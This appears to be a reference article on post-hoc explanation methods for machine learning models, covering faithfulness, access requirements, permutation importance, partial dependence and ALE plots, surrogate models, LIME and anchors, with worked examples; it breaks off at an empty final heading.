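# Post-hoc explanation methods for machine learning models: what they need, how mature they are and where they fail

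## What a post-hoc explanation is and what it takes to make one

Post-hoc explanation methods take a trained machine learning model and produce an account of its outputs without changing the model. They belong to explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the field that tries to make the behaviour of such models understandable to people. As examples of people with quite different needs, the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2025) mentions a judge wondering how far to rely on a bail risk score, a doctor thinking of overruling an automated diagnosis, and developers looking for bugs.

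### Why anyone needs one

A trained model is a function, f, that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). The input consists of features x₁ to x_d, such as a patient's age (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020, *Explaining by Removing*). For a bank, x might hold an applicant's income and debt, and f(x) might be a credit score. Training sets the numbers inside f, called parameters or weights, so that the outputs fit past data.

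A person can simply read some functions. Suppose the bank's model is

f(x) = 300 + 4 × income − 2 × debt,

with both amounts in thousands. Each extra thousand of income adds four points and each extra thousand of debt takes two away, and there is nothing more to know about it. This is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to read directly. Mumuni and Mumuni (2025), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, put linear models like this one among the most interpretable, together with rule sets and decision trees. They add a warning: when features are correlated, even these coefficients stop being a good guide to what each feature contributes.

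A neural network is also just arithmetic, but there is far too much of it to follow by hand. The input passes through many layers of multiplications and non-linear steps, and a single prediction can take millions of multiplications, according to *Methods Overview*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's textbook on interpretable machine learning. Anyone who has the model file can print every weight and still not understand how the model made a prediction.

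The phrase "black box" covers two different properties, which ISO separates. A closed box is a system from which a program can obtain only the outputs. An opaque box is a system whose structure does not hold its decision process in an intelligible form. If the bank keeps its formula secret, the two-feature credit score above is closed but not opaque. A neural network that anyone can download is the reverse.

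### An account from outside the model

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a trained model's output, produced by a separate procedure, the explainer, that leaves the model unchanged. An interpretable model's formula is its own explanation, whereas a post-hoc explanation is separate from the model and may not match it. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) describes the explanation as an output of the explanation method, not of the model. Two explainers can therefore give different accounts of the same prediction.

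Researchers have long disagreed about whether this separation is a fatal weakness. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) grants that post-hoc methods can succeed, but argues that they cannot guarantee it for a model whose training did nothing to support them. An advantage of post-hoc methods is that they work on models that already exist, which are most of the models people want explained. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) points out that they can often be applied to interpretable models too.

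Post-hoc methods differ in what they explain and which models they work on. A local explanation covers a single prediction (why did this applicant score 400?), while a global one covers the model's behaviour over a whole population of inputs (what does the model mostly rely on?). The two can differ because a feature that hardly matters on average may determine the prediction in an unusual case. A model-agnostic method needs only the model's inputs and outputs, while a model-specific method works only on a particular kind of model, such as trees or neural networks. Post-hoc methods can be either, although people sometimes use "post-hoc" and "model-agnostic" as synonyms.

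*Methods Overview* describes four steps that most model-agnostic explainers follow. The explainer samples data, intervenes on it (for example, by changing a feature), collects the model's predictions for the altered data, and aggregates the results into a number or a plot. The result is very often a feature attribution, which gives each feature a number for how much it contributed to the output.

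### Compared with what?

A contribution needs something to be measured against. This is the baseline, a reference input or set of inputs, and its choice matters more than newcomers expect. Take an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 30, whose score under the formula above is 400. For a linear model, the natural contribution of a feature is its coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the baseline's value. Here are two reasonable baselines:

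| Baseline | Baseline's score | Contribution of income | Contribution of debt | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average applicant (income 50, debt 20) | 460 | −40 | −20 | −60 |
| Average applicant in the same trade (income 35, debt 10) | 420 | +20 | −40 | −20 |

Both rows are correct, and each adds up to the gap between the applicant's score and that row's baseline score. But the applicant's income lowers the score more than any other feature in one row and raises it in the other. Only the baseline differs between the rows, so an attribution is incomplete without its baseline.

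A complex model has no coefficient to multiply, so many explainers simulate removing a feature and record how the output changes. Covert and colleagues found that 26 methods, including several of the most popular, work this way. The methods differ in how they remove the feature: some substitute a neutral value such as zero, some average over values drawn from data, and some train separate models without the feature. They also differ in the behaviour they track (a single prediction, or the error over a dataset) and in how they summarise the results as one score per feature.

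Removing a feature by replacing its value can create an off-distribution input, an artificial case unlike anything in the data. An example is an applicant whose age has been changed to 19 but whose record still says "thirty years in work". The model still returns a number for this case, and that number goes into the explanation with the rest, even though training gave no reason to expect it to be sensible. *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019) identifies the problem in its title. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, call importance methods that shuffle features freely "flawed" for this reason. Masking part of an image causes the same problem, and *Activation-Deactivation* (2025) proposes switching off parts of the model instead.

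### Faithful or merely convincing

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what the model does. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, show why the difference matters by describing a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome here, because the judge would at least ignore one that looked like nonsense.

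People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful just by inspecting it. As Jacovi and Goldberg observe, anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. They also think a perfectly faithful explanation is close to a contradiction, since an explanation is an approximation and leaves things out, and they would rather measure faithfulness by degree. In their view, the claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" must also be verified. Six years after their paper, there is still no agreed measure of faithfulness. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly and their proxies for it rest on different assumptions.

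ISO defines a weaker property that is easier to check, behavioural accuracy, which is how well the outcomes an explanation leads to match the system's decisions. The rule "reject everyone under 25" could match nearly all the decisions of a model that ignores age and uses years in work. ISO also accepts that an explanation for an end user can favour comprehension and control over faithfulness to the system's inner workings. That seems reasonable for someone who wants to know what to change in a loan application, but it would not be enough for the judge.

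### What the explainer must have access to

Methods differ widely in how much of the model they need. In rising order of what the owner has to hand over:

1. Queries only. The explainer sends inputs and records outputs. A ceteris paribus plot needs nothing else: vary one feature of one input, hold the rest fixed, and draw the curve of predictions.
2. Reference data. The explainer also needs a sample of ordinary inputs, as a baseline or as a supply of replacement values. Shapley values, which divide a prediction among the features, are an example.
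3. Gradients. A gradient is the set of slopes of f at a point: how fast the output changes as each feature changes slightly. Integrated gradients, a method for neural networks, accumulates these slopes between a baseline and the input.
4. Internal activations. These are the numbers that the inner units of a network produce for a given input. Concept vectors tie patterns in them to ideas a person would recognise. Such methods, as *UNBOX* (2026) notes, need the model's internals or examples that people have annotated with concepts.
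5. Training data. Influence functions estimate how much a particular training example contributed to an output. *Towards Visually Explaining Statistical Tests with Applications in Biomedical Imaging* (2026) groups them with other methods that search for influential samples instead of influential features.
6. Retraining. Leave-one-feature-out trains the model again without a feature and measures how much the error grows.

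This order is approximate. *On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (Cai and Wunder, 2023) estimates gradient-like explanations from queries alone, so a user without access to gradients can sometimes still get this kind of explanation. The same method may also need different levels of access for different inputs. LIME, which fits a simple model around one prediction, fills in default values when it explains an image, but for a table it draws replacements from a distribution, which normally has to come from data. Retraining fits the definition of post-hoc only loosely. It leaves the original model unchanged but compares it with a second model trained without the feature, which may have learned to rely on a correlated feature instead. The result describes what training can achieve without the feature, which is not quite the same as how f uses it.

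Which rung someone can reach depends partly on power. A bank's own developers can have all six, but outsiders usually cannot. *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (2024) notes that commercial models are typically reachable only through an interface and that vendors do not share their training data. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the outside evaluators who test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities can often only query them.

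Auditors have their own names for these levels. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) calls queries alone black-box access, a limited view of the internals grey-box access, and full access to weights, activations and gradients white-box access. It calls access to training data and documentation "outside-the-box". *GenXAI*, however, counts the training data as part of white-box access, so an auditor promised "white-box access" should ask whether that includes the data. Casper and colleagues also argue that explanations from queries alone are often unreliable.

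### The international specification

The current international document on explainability is ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission published in September 2025. INCITS (2026), a US standards body, has adopted it unchanged. The document is a technical specification that serves as a guide, with definitions, the aims of different stakeholders, advice for each stage of a system's life, and a catalogue of methods. It uses "explainability" as an umbrella term and does not separate it from "interpretability". This is probably wise, because Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, finds three incompatible views of how the two words relate.

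ISO sorts the technical approaches into four groups:

- Empirical analysis studies how a model behaves on data, for instance through error analysis or through ablation, the removal of a component to see what changes.
- Post-hoc methods form the second group, which ISO divides into local and global.
- Inherently interpretable components are models or parts of models that people can read.
- Architecture- and task-driven methods design the system so that it yields explanations, for example by splitting a task into steps or by having the model generate a rationale along with its answer.

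Empirical and post-hoc methods are hard to separate, since error analysis also examines a model after training. If a chatbot gives reasons as part of its output, those reasons belong to the last group, architecture and task, rather than to post-hoc explanation. An annex covers concerns and limitations, which in ISO's March 2025 draft include over-interpretation, excessive persuasion, and security and privacy.

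### Four questions about maturity

The ISO specification has no clause on how mature the methods are, and in a catalogue a well-tested tool and a recent idea can look alike. The following four questions for assessing maturity are this reference's own.

1. Is the estimated quantity defined? Two competent people with the same model, data and settings should be able to write down the same target before either runs any code. "The contribution of income relative to the average applicant", for the linear score above, passes. "The importance of income" does not, because, as *Methods Overview* says, each importance method defines importance differently.
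2. Is there an exact algorithm, or a known error? Many explainers rely on random samples. That is no disgrace, provided the user can find out how far the result may lie from the target.
3. Is there maintained software? This means code that somebody still repairs and that runs with current models. Popularity is a poor stand-in. *When Explanations Cannot Be Read* (2026) charts the adoption of ten methods by their stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site, but a package keeps its stars long after its last repair.
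4. Has the method helped on a real task? The best evidence comes from people doing their actual work with the explanations and without them. Studies with volunteers on simplified tasks count for less, and scores that a computer calculates with no people involved count for less again.

The fourth question is separate from faithfulness, and neither can substitute for the other. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (2026) distinguishes correctness, which is a property of the explanation, from understanding, which is a state of the user. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with this system because they would learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, but the highlights would not show how the model reached any of its answers.

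## Summaries of a whole model: permutation importance and effect plots

Permutation importance measures how much a model's accuracy depends on each feature. Effect plots show how its predictions change as one feature changes. Both are global and model-agnostic, and they suit tabular data, where each column means something by itself.

### Shuffling one column

Leo Breiman introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which average the predictions of many decision trees. The general procedure is short:

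1. Take a table of inputs with known correct answers and compute the model's average error on it.
2. Shuffle one feature's column, so that each row receives another row's value. Leave everything else alone.
3. Compute the error of the same model on the altered table and subtract the original error.
4. Repeat with fresh shuffles and average the results, then move on to the next feature.

As a formula, the importance of feature j is

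PIⱼ = (1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(x̃ᵢ)) − (1/n) Σᵢ L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ)),

where yᵢ is the correct answer for row i, x̃ᵢ is that row with a shuffled value of feature j, and L is the loss, the chosen measure of error (squared error, for example). Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, divide the two errors instead of subtracting them. Their score of 2 means that shuffling doubles the error, and a score of 1 means no reliance at all.

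Permutation importance needs labelled data, so someone who can query a bank's model but has no record of who repaid cannot compute it. They could still measure how much the predictions change when a feature is shuffled, but that is a different quantity, because predictions can change a lot without getting worse on average.

Dropping a feature and retraining tests something different from shuffling its column (see the previous section), and the results can differ a good deal. *xplainfi* (Burk, Ewald and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the target is 2x₁ + x₃ plus a little noise, and x₂ has no effect but has a correlation of 0.8 with x₁. Shuffling columns for a random forest gives x₁ a score of 6.67 and x₃ a score of 1.82, a ratio of 3.7. Dropping columns and retraining gives a ratio of only about 1.5, because the new forest can use x₂ to recover part of what it lost with x₁.

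### A feature and its exact copy

An extreme case makes the problem easier to see. Suppose the target equals x₁, and x₂ is an exact copy of x₁, both with variance 1. One model is f = x₁ and another is f = (x₁ + x₂)/2. Both are perfect, with an error of zero. The table gives the mean squared error after each intervention:

| Model | Shuffle x₁ | Shuffle x₂ | Shuffle both in the same order | Drop either one and retrain |
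|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = x₁ | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| f = (x₁ + x₂)/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0 |

The factor of 2 arises because the shuffled value is in effect an independent draw, and the squared difference between two independent draws averages twice the variance. In the second model, each column has half the weight, so every error is half as large and every squared error a quarter as large. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, prove that for a linear model fitted by least squares, the expected score is 2β² times the feature's variance, where β is the feature's coefficient.

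The two models make identical predictions on every real row, so no accuracy test on ordinary data could tell them apart. Yet x₂ is irrelevant to only one of them. (Equally accurate models that work differently are also a source of uncertainty.) The two models' permutation importance scores differ only because shuffling creates rows in which x₁ and x₂ disagree, which never happens in the data.

A low score can therefore mean that the model relies on several similar columns at once. *Learning Topological Features of $\widehat Z$-invariants* (2026), which applies the method to a problem in mathematics, warns that it can underestimate the importance of correlated features. Checking for this by shuffling similar columns together, as in the fourth column of the table, takes little computation.

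### Why correlated features cause trouble

The strange rows do little harm with a linear model, since the score still reflects the coefficient, but they can distort the scores of flexible models. Hooker and Mentch simulated ten features with known coefficients and gave two of them, x₁ and x₂, a correlation of 0.9. Permutation importance ranked the features correctly for linear models, but for random forests and neural networks it ranked x₁ and x₂ above three other features with exactly the same coefficient, and often above one with a larger coefficient.

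Their explanation is that shuffling forces the model to extrapolate to inputs unlike its training data. If x₁ and x₂ rise together, the training data contain no rows with a high x₁ and a low x₂, but shuffling x₂ creates them. A decision tree predicts for such a row by averaging the training rows that share its branch, which may come from either end of the data. Shuffling x₂ then changes the forest's predictions even when x₂ has no effect on the target, so x₂ appears important. Neural networks' predictions vary erratically in such regions, with a similar result.

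The problem also occurs outside simulations. *Machine Learning for Event Reconstruction in Imaging Atmospheric Cherenkov Telescopes* (2026) uses permutation importance on gamma-ray data in which one feature, density, is calculated from size, width and length. Shuffling width alone produces events whose density is inconsistent with their width. In bike-rental data, Hooker and Mentch found that temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation importance but quite low when they retrained the model after shuffling.

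*Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, the later version of the paper, argues that the alternatives all require another model, either a retrained predictor or a model of how the features depend on one another. Conditional permutation uses the second kind to draw each replacement from values that are plausible given the rest of the row, so an applicant with thirty years of work experience is never given an age of 19. In the simulation by Burk and colleagues, a conditional version lowered the score of x₁ from 6.67 to 3.06 and that of the irrelevant x₂ from 0.15 to 0.004. The score of x₃, which is not correlated with another feature, barely changed.

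These corrections can be very large. Borgonovo and colleagues fitted a linear regression with interaction terms to Boston house prices. Under free shuffling, a zoning feature had the highest importance, about 220. Their main conditional method reduced it to 0.72, while another, based on artificial "knockoff" copies of the features, reduced it only to 54. A conditional score therefore depends heavily on how one models the features. For a random forest on the same data, the corrections made little difference.

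Conditional scores can also miss a feature that the model depends on. In the example of the exact copy, x₂ determines x₁, so the only plausible replacement for x₁ is its current value. The conditional importance of x₁ is therefore zero, even in the model f = x₁. Zhu and Apley (2025), in *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects*, consider this kind of underestimation just as worrying as extrapolation. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise* (2026) takes the opposite view and criticizes ordinary permutation importance because a redundant feature's score does not necessarily fall to zero as the correlation approaches 1.

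This disagreement arises mostly because people are asking different questions. A hospital deciding which blood test to stop paying for wants to know what each test adds to the others, so a duplicate test should score zero. But a zero could badly mislead an auditor who is checking whether the model's formula uses a protected characteristic.

### Curves instead of scores

An importance score has no direction. A model could rely heavily on income without the score revealing whether more income helps. A partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman introduced in 2001, supplies the direction: set the feature to a value v in every row, average the predictions, and repeat for other values of v. Writing rᵢ for the other features in row i,

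PD(v) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(v, rᵢ).

Partial dependence plots need no labels, but their averaging can hide effects that differ between groups. Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, simulated data in which raising x₂ by one unit lowers the target by 5 when x₃ is negative and raises it by 5 otherwise. The two groups are about equally large, so the effects cancel. The partial dependence curve is therefore almost flat, and anyone who saw only that curve would conclude that x₂ hardly matters.

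Individual conditional expectation (ICE) plots show differences hidden by the average curve, because they draw a separate curve for each row. These are the ceteris paribus curves of the previous section, plotted together. In the simulation they form two clear bundles, one rising and one falling. In the Boston housing data, the average curve for the age of homes was also largely flat, but the individual curves rose in areas where homes had many rooms and fell where they had few. Starting all the curves from a common point makes such splits easier to see.

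ICE curves do not solve the problem of correlated features, since they too pass through combinations that never occur. Accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, introduced, mostly avoid them by making only small changes to real rows:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that each hold about the same number of rows.
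2. For each row in an interval, move the feature to the upper edge and then to the lower edge, and subtract the second prediction from the first.
3. Average these differences within the interval.
4. Add up the averages from the lowest interval to the one that contains v, and shift the curve so that its mean is zero.

In symbols,

ALE(v) = Σₖ (1/nₖ) Σᵢ [f(zₖ, rᵢ) − f(zₖ₋₁, rᵢ)] − c.

The outer sum runs over the intervals up to v, and the inner sum runs over the nₖ rows in interval k, which extends from zₖ₋₁ to zₖ. The constant c centres the effect.

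Taking differences within a row removes the influence of the other features. If f = x₁ + x₂², the x₂² is the same in both predictions and cancels, leaving just the change in x₁. Apley fitted a large decision tree to 200 points from this function, with x₁ and x₂ nearly equal. The partial dependence curve for x₁ was much too high at low values, because the tree overestimated the target in a corner of the feature space that had no data, whereas the ALE curve stayed close to the truth. ALE also needs fewer predictions, two per row however many intervals there are, while a partial dependence curve with 50 points needs 50 per row.

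ALE still averages local effects, so the effects of −5 and +5 in the simulation by Goldstein and colleagues would cancel, just as they do in partial dependence. Apley doubts that a single-feature curve means much when strong interactions and correlated features occur together.

ALE also needs plenty of data in every interval. Heiß, Bögel and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Error Sources in Global Feature Effect Estimation*, compared curves computed on training rows with those computed on a smaller held-out set. For one feature of an overfitted model, with 1,250 rows in all, switching to held-out data raised the variance of the ALE curve from 0.10 to 0.60, but raised the variance of the partial dependence curve only from 0.23 to 0.24. They conclude that using the training data is safe for effect plots and often preferable. Averaging over cross-validation folds is a good alternative if the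 model may overfit.

### What they are good for, and how mature they are

These methods suit auditing and debugging. If a customer number ranks as the most important feature, something is wrong with the data. An effect plot will show if the predicted risk of a loan falls as debt rises. Fisher and colleagues also studied a model they could not query, COMPAS, a proprietary score for the risk that a defendant will reoffend. They examined how much models that predict COMPAS scores well could rely on race and sex, and concluded that race, sex and their proxies were probably not the dominant factors in COMPAS. That conclusion assumes that at least one of those models relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does.

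These summaries do not explain why the bank refused a particular applicant. Permutation importance gives every applicant the same list of feature importances. The applicant's ICE curve comes closer because it shows what the model would have predicted for them at other incomes, but it does not divide the score among the features.

Permutation importance, partial dependence and ALE are mature by most of the standards in the previous section. Each has an exact definition once the user has fixed the data and settings, and repeating the shuffling shows how much it affects the result. Burk and colleagues list implementations of permutation importance in scikit-learn, the standard Python library for machine learning, and in several R packages, one of which, iml, is no longer in active development. R users can compute ALE with Apley's ALEPlot or the newer ale package, which *Statistical inference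 using machine learning and classical techniques* (2023) describes.

Conditional importance is less settled. Burk and colleagues knew of no general R implementation for arbitrary models before their own. *Semi-knockoffs* (2026) reports that conditional permutation performs well in experiments but that standard t-tests on its scores are invalid.

Researchers use the established methods. For example, *BRP-GABLE* (2026) draws ALE curves with 20 intervals for a model of survival times. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026), a survey of simulation practice, recommends partial dependence and ICE for independent inputs and ALE for correlated ones. But none of these works tests whether the methods help people with a real task.

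## Simple models fitted to a complex one: global surrogates, LIME and anchors

A surrogate model is a simple model trained to imitate a complex one, so it describes all the features together, whereas an effect plot describes one at a time. If a small decision tree gives almost the same credit scores as a bank's neural network, people can read the tree instead. A global surrogate imitates the complex model everywhere, while LIME fits a simple model that imitates it near a single input. Anchors replace the simple model with a single if-then rule.

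### Imitating the whole model

Fitting a global surrogate takes ordinary machine learning tools and no labels:

1. Collect a table of inputs and record the complex model's prediction for each.
2. Train a small tree or a linear model g on the same inputs, with those predictions as the target in place of the true outcomes.
3. On inputs held back from the training, measure how closely g imitates f.

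The usual measure is

R² = 1 − Σᵢ [g(xᵢ) − f(xᵢ)]² / Σᵢ [f(xᵢ) − f̄]²,

where f̄ is the complex model's average prediction. A perfect copy scores 1, and a surrogate that always predicts the average scores 0. The true outcomes play no part, so a surrogate can be an excellent copy of a bad model. There is no agreed R² above which a copy is good enough. If it is very close to 1, the bank might as well use the tree and retire the network.

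A high R² can hide large errors for a small group. Suppose a model's scores for 1,000 applicants have a standard deviation of 100 points, and 50 of the applicants are self-employed. A surrogate matches the other 950 scores exactly but is wrong by 80 points for every self-employed applicant. Its mean squared error is 0.05 × 80² = 320, against a variance of 10,000, so R² is 0.97. Yet an explanation based on this surrogate would misrepresent how the original model scored a self-employed applicant. Computing the error separately for each group exposes the problem, but only for groups that somebody thinks to check.

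### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave up on imitating the whole model and asked only for a good imitation near the input in question. Their method, Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME), works as follows:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can understand, such as the words of a review.
2. Make many altered copies, each with a random selection of parts switched off.
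3. Query the model on every copy.
4. Give each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original.
5. Fit a linear model that predicts the model's outputs from which parts are on, using at most K parts. Its coefficients are the explanation.

Formally, the explanation is the simple model g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g),

where L measures how badly g imitates f near x, and Ω penalises complexity. For linear explanations,

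L = Σ πₓ(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]², with πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²).

Here z′ is a row of ones and zeros that records which parts are on, z is the corresponding input to the model, and D is a distance. The width σ sets how fast the weight falls with distance. Ω is infinite if g uses more than K parts. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so the algorithm picks them with the lasso, a regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

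What counts as a part depends on the data:

- In text, a part is a word, and switching it off deletes it.
- In an image, a part is a superpixel, a patch of adjoining pixels with similar colours. Switching it off paints it grey.
- In a table, a part is a statement such as "income is in the same quarter of the data as this applicant's". The default software cuts each numerical feature into four bins of equal count, and "off" means drawing a value from another bin.

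The chapter *LIME* in Molnar's textbook applies the method to a YouTube comment, "For Christmas Song visit my channel! ;)", which a decision tree classifies as spam with a probability of 0.99. In the altered copies of the comment shown in the chapter, the probability stays at 0.99 when "channel!" is kept and falls to 0.17 when it is removed. LIME therefore gives "channel!" a large positive weight and the other words it lists a weight of zero.

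Some behaviour cannot appear in an explanation of this kind. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No selection of superpixels can show that the model relies on the tone, because the tone covers the whole image.

LIME's creators got encouraging results in their own tests. On models simple enough for the important words to be known, LIME identified more than 90% of those words. It also revealed that a classifier which separated posts about atheism from posts about Christianity with 94% accuracy was relying on words like "Posting" and "Host" from the message headers. On web pages about the same subjects, the classifier's accuracy was only 57%. In another test, they deliberately trained a bad model on 20 photographs in which all the wolves, and none of the huskies, had snow behind them. Of 27 graduate students, 10 trusted the model before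 they saw LIME's explanations and 3 trusted it afterwards. The same students answered both times, so a second look at the photographs may account for some of the change.

### How near is near?

The width of the neighbourhood can determine the result. For example, suppose a model has one feature, with f(x) = 1 if x > 0 and 0 otherwise. To explain its output at x = 1, we can fit a straight line to the model's outputs on samples from a normal distribution centred on 1 with standard deviation s. Sampling this way replaces the weights. With many samples, the slope approaches φ(1/s)/s, where φ is the standard normal density.

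| s | Fitted slope | R² of the line | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0005 | 0.0006 | 0.00003 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.44 | 0.075 |
| 2 | 0.18 | 0.58 | 0.089 |

The function is flat at x = 1, so its true slope there is zero. The narrow neighbourhood gives a slope close to zero but doesn't show that the output drops to 0 one unit away. The wider ones capture the drop but represent it as a gradual slope that exists nowhere in the model. This fitted slope is steepest at s = 1, the distance to the threshold, and is shallower at larger s.

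The width of the neighbourhood has to depend on the question. An engineer worried about small measurement errors needs a narrow one, while an applicant who could realistically raise their income by a quarter needs a wider one. The quality of the fit doesn't settle the choice, because R² is highest for the widest neighbourhood in the table and squared error is lowest for the narrowest.

With curved functions, changing the neighbourhood's width can even reverse the sign of a feature's estimated effect. Molnar's *LIME* chapter gives an example and calls the choice of neighbourhood the method's biggest problem with tabular data. Its best advice is to try several widths and see whether the explanations make sense, but this is little help to someone who needs the explanation to understand the model.

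### What the weights converge to

LIME's samples are random, so repeated runs give somewhat different weights, and Bayesian versions of the method attach error bars to them. With enough samples the weights settle. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) derived the values they settle on for a slightly simplified version of LIME for tabular data. If the model is linear, each weight is proportional to the model's slope for that feature, so features that the model ignores get zero. However, the constant of proportionality differs between features and depends on the width. For f = 10x₁ − 10x₂, where both features matter equally, one setting gave weights of about 11.4 and −4.1. Reducing the width from 1 to 0.53 removed x₂ from the explanation.

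The default software has different quirks, as Garreau and von Luxburg found in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (2020). When the width is large, their formula for the weight of a feature simplifies to

(average prediction with the feature in the input's own bin) − (average prediction with it in another bin).

The other features vary over their whole range in both averages, so this quantity is not very local. The default width is also large. Garreau and von Luxburg give it as √(0.75d) for d features, so a sample that differs from the input in every feature still gets a weight of e^(−2/3), or 0.51, compared with 1 for a sample that matches it in every feature. They consider the default satisfactory because the surrogate's coefficients shrink towards zero, and can change sign, at small widths. That is reasonable, but the large width makes the explanation less local as well as more stable.

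For a linear model, the simplified formula holds at any width. Take the credit score from the first section, 300 + 4 × income − 2 × debt, and suppose incomes are spread evenly between 0 and 100. These are the weights for income:

| Applicant's income | Weight with four bins | Weight with five bins |
|---|---|---|
| 49 | −67 | 0 |
| 51 | +67 | 0 |

With four bins, an income of 49 falls in the 25–50 bin, whose average is about 16.7 below that of the other bins. At 4 points per thousand, that is a difference of about 67 points. An extra two thousand raises the applicant's score by only 8 points but moves them into the next bin, so the explanation shows income as favourable instead of unfavourable. With five bins, both applicants are in the middle bin, whose average equals that of the others, so the explanation shows no effect of income. Garreau and von Luxburg observed the same cancellation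 with ten features at once. Two applicants in the same bins for every feature always get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise, even if the model's outputs for them differ.

The theory is less useful for deciding how many samples to draw. With ten features and four bins, convergence is guaranteed only with more than 10¹⁷ samples. The default is 5,000, and in experiments with linear models, the weights computed from that many samples closely matched the predicted ones. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proves a similar result for documents and also finds that the weight of the word "came" changes from negative at a kernel width of about 0.1 to positive above 0.2.

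### Repairs to the sampling

LIME for tabular data samples each feature independently, even when the features are strongly correlated. Like free shuffling in permutation importance, this creates off-distribution inputs, and LIME then fits its linear surrogate to the model's outputs on those inputs.

Researchers have proposed many repairs to LIME. *ABLE* (2025) lists GLIME, CALIME and USLIME among the variants that change the sampling. Its own method fits the local model to adversarial pairs, which are points that are close together but on opposite sides of the complex model's decision boundary. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) samples from a ball around the input and fits a flexible curve made of joined pieces. Its errors were significantly lower than LIME's on every dataset and classifier tested, and varied less. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) keeps LIME's general scheme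 but replaces the linear model with a tree-shaped neural network.

A more flexible surrogate should imitate the model better, but it is harder to read than five weights. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* measures fidelity by R² on the generated neighbourhood, so a high score shows only that the surrogate matches the model on those artificial samples. If many of them are off-distribution, even an excellent fit is little evidence that the surrogate matches the model on realistic inputs. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, treat the distribution of the altered inputs as part of what defines the explanation and want studies to report it; without it, readers cannot tell what a LIME weight refers to.

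### Anchors

LIME's inventors also found that its weights don't indicate which inputs they apply to. In one of their examples, LIME gives "not" a positive weight in "This movie is not bad." A reader who applied that weight to a review containing "not good" would predict the wrong answer. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) therefore proposes explaining a prediction with a rule, called an anchor, that is enough to keep the prediction fixed. For the same review, the anchor is that if "not" and "bad" are both present, the model predicts "positive".

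Two numbers describe a rule A:

- Precision is the probability that an altered input z gets the same prediction as x, given that z satisfies A.
- Coverage is the probability that an altered input satisfies A in the first place.

The algorithm looks for the rule with the highest coverage among those whose precision is, with high probability, at least a chosen level, such as 0.95. There are too many possible rules to test them all, so it uses beam search. It starts from an empty rule, which applies to everything, and adds one condition at a time. At each round it keeps several of the most precise candidates and extends those.

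Estimating a rule's precision takes many queries to the model. Even if every sample matches, it takes 59 samples to be 95% confident that the precision exceeds 0.95. A bandit algorithm reduces the total by directing each new query to the candidate rules that are still hard to separate. According to the documentation of Alibi, a Python library of explainers, these calls to the model can otherwise be a bottleneck.

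The credit score shows how a rule differs from a set of weights. Suppose the bank refuses scores below 460, and an applicant with an income of 40 and a debt of 30 scores 400. "Income at most 45 and debt at least 15" is an anchor with a precision of 1, because no one who satisfies it can score above 450. The rule specifies a group of people whom the bank would refuse, which no list of weights does. But it does not show whether income matters more than debt, and it does not cover someone with an income of 46, whom the bank may also refuse. Other rules can be just as precise, such as "income at most 54 and debt at least 30". An applicant who wants to know what to change would learn little from either rule.

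In a user study by Ribeiro and colleagues, people with anchors predicted the model's behaviour on new inputs more accurately, and with less effort, than people with linear explanations. However, an anchor's stated precision is measured on altered inputs, which may not resemble real ones. For tables, the method keeps the anchored values and samples the rest of the row as a whole, which distorts the data less than LIME's independent draws. For images, it covers everything outside the anchor with another picture. The resulting images include beagles underwater and a beagle with a human body, which Ribeiro and colleagues call bizarre.

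Predictions close to the decision boundary may need long anchors that apply to very few cases. The Alan Turing Institute warns in its entry on the method that the search may find no suitable rule if the required precision is too strict, and that cutting continuous features into ranges creates arbitrary thresholds. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that anchors are uninformative for decision trees of unrestricted depth.

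### When to use them

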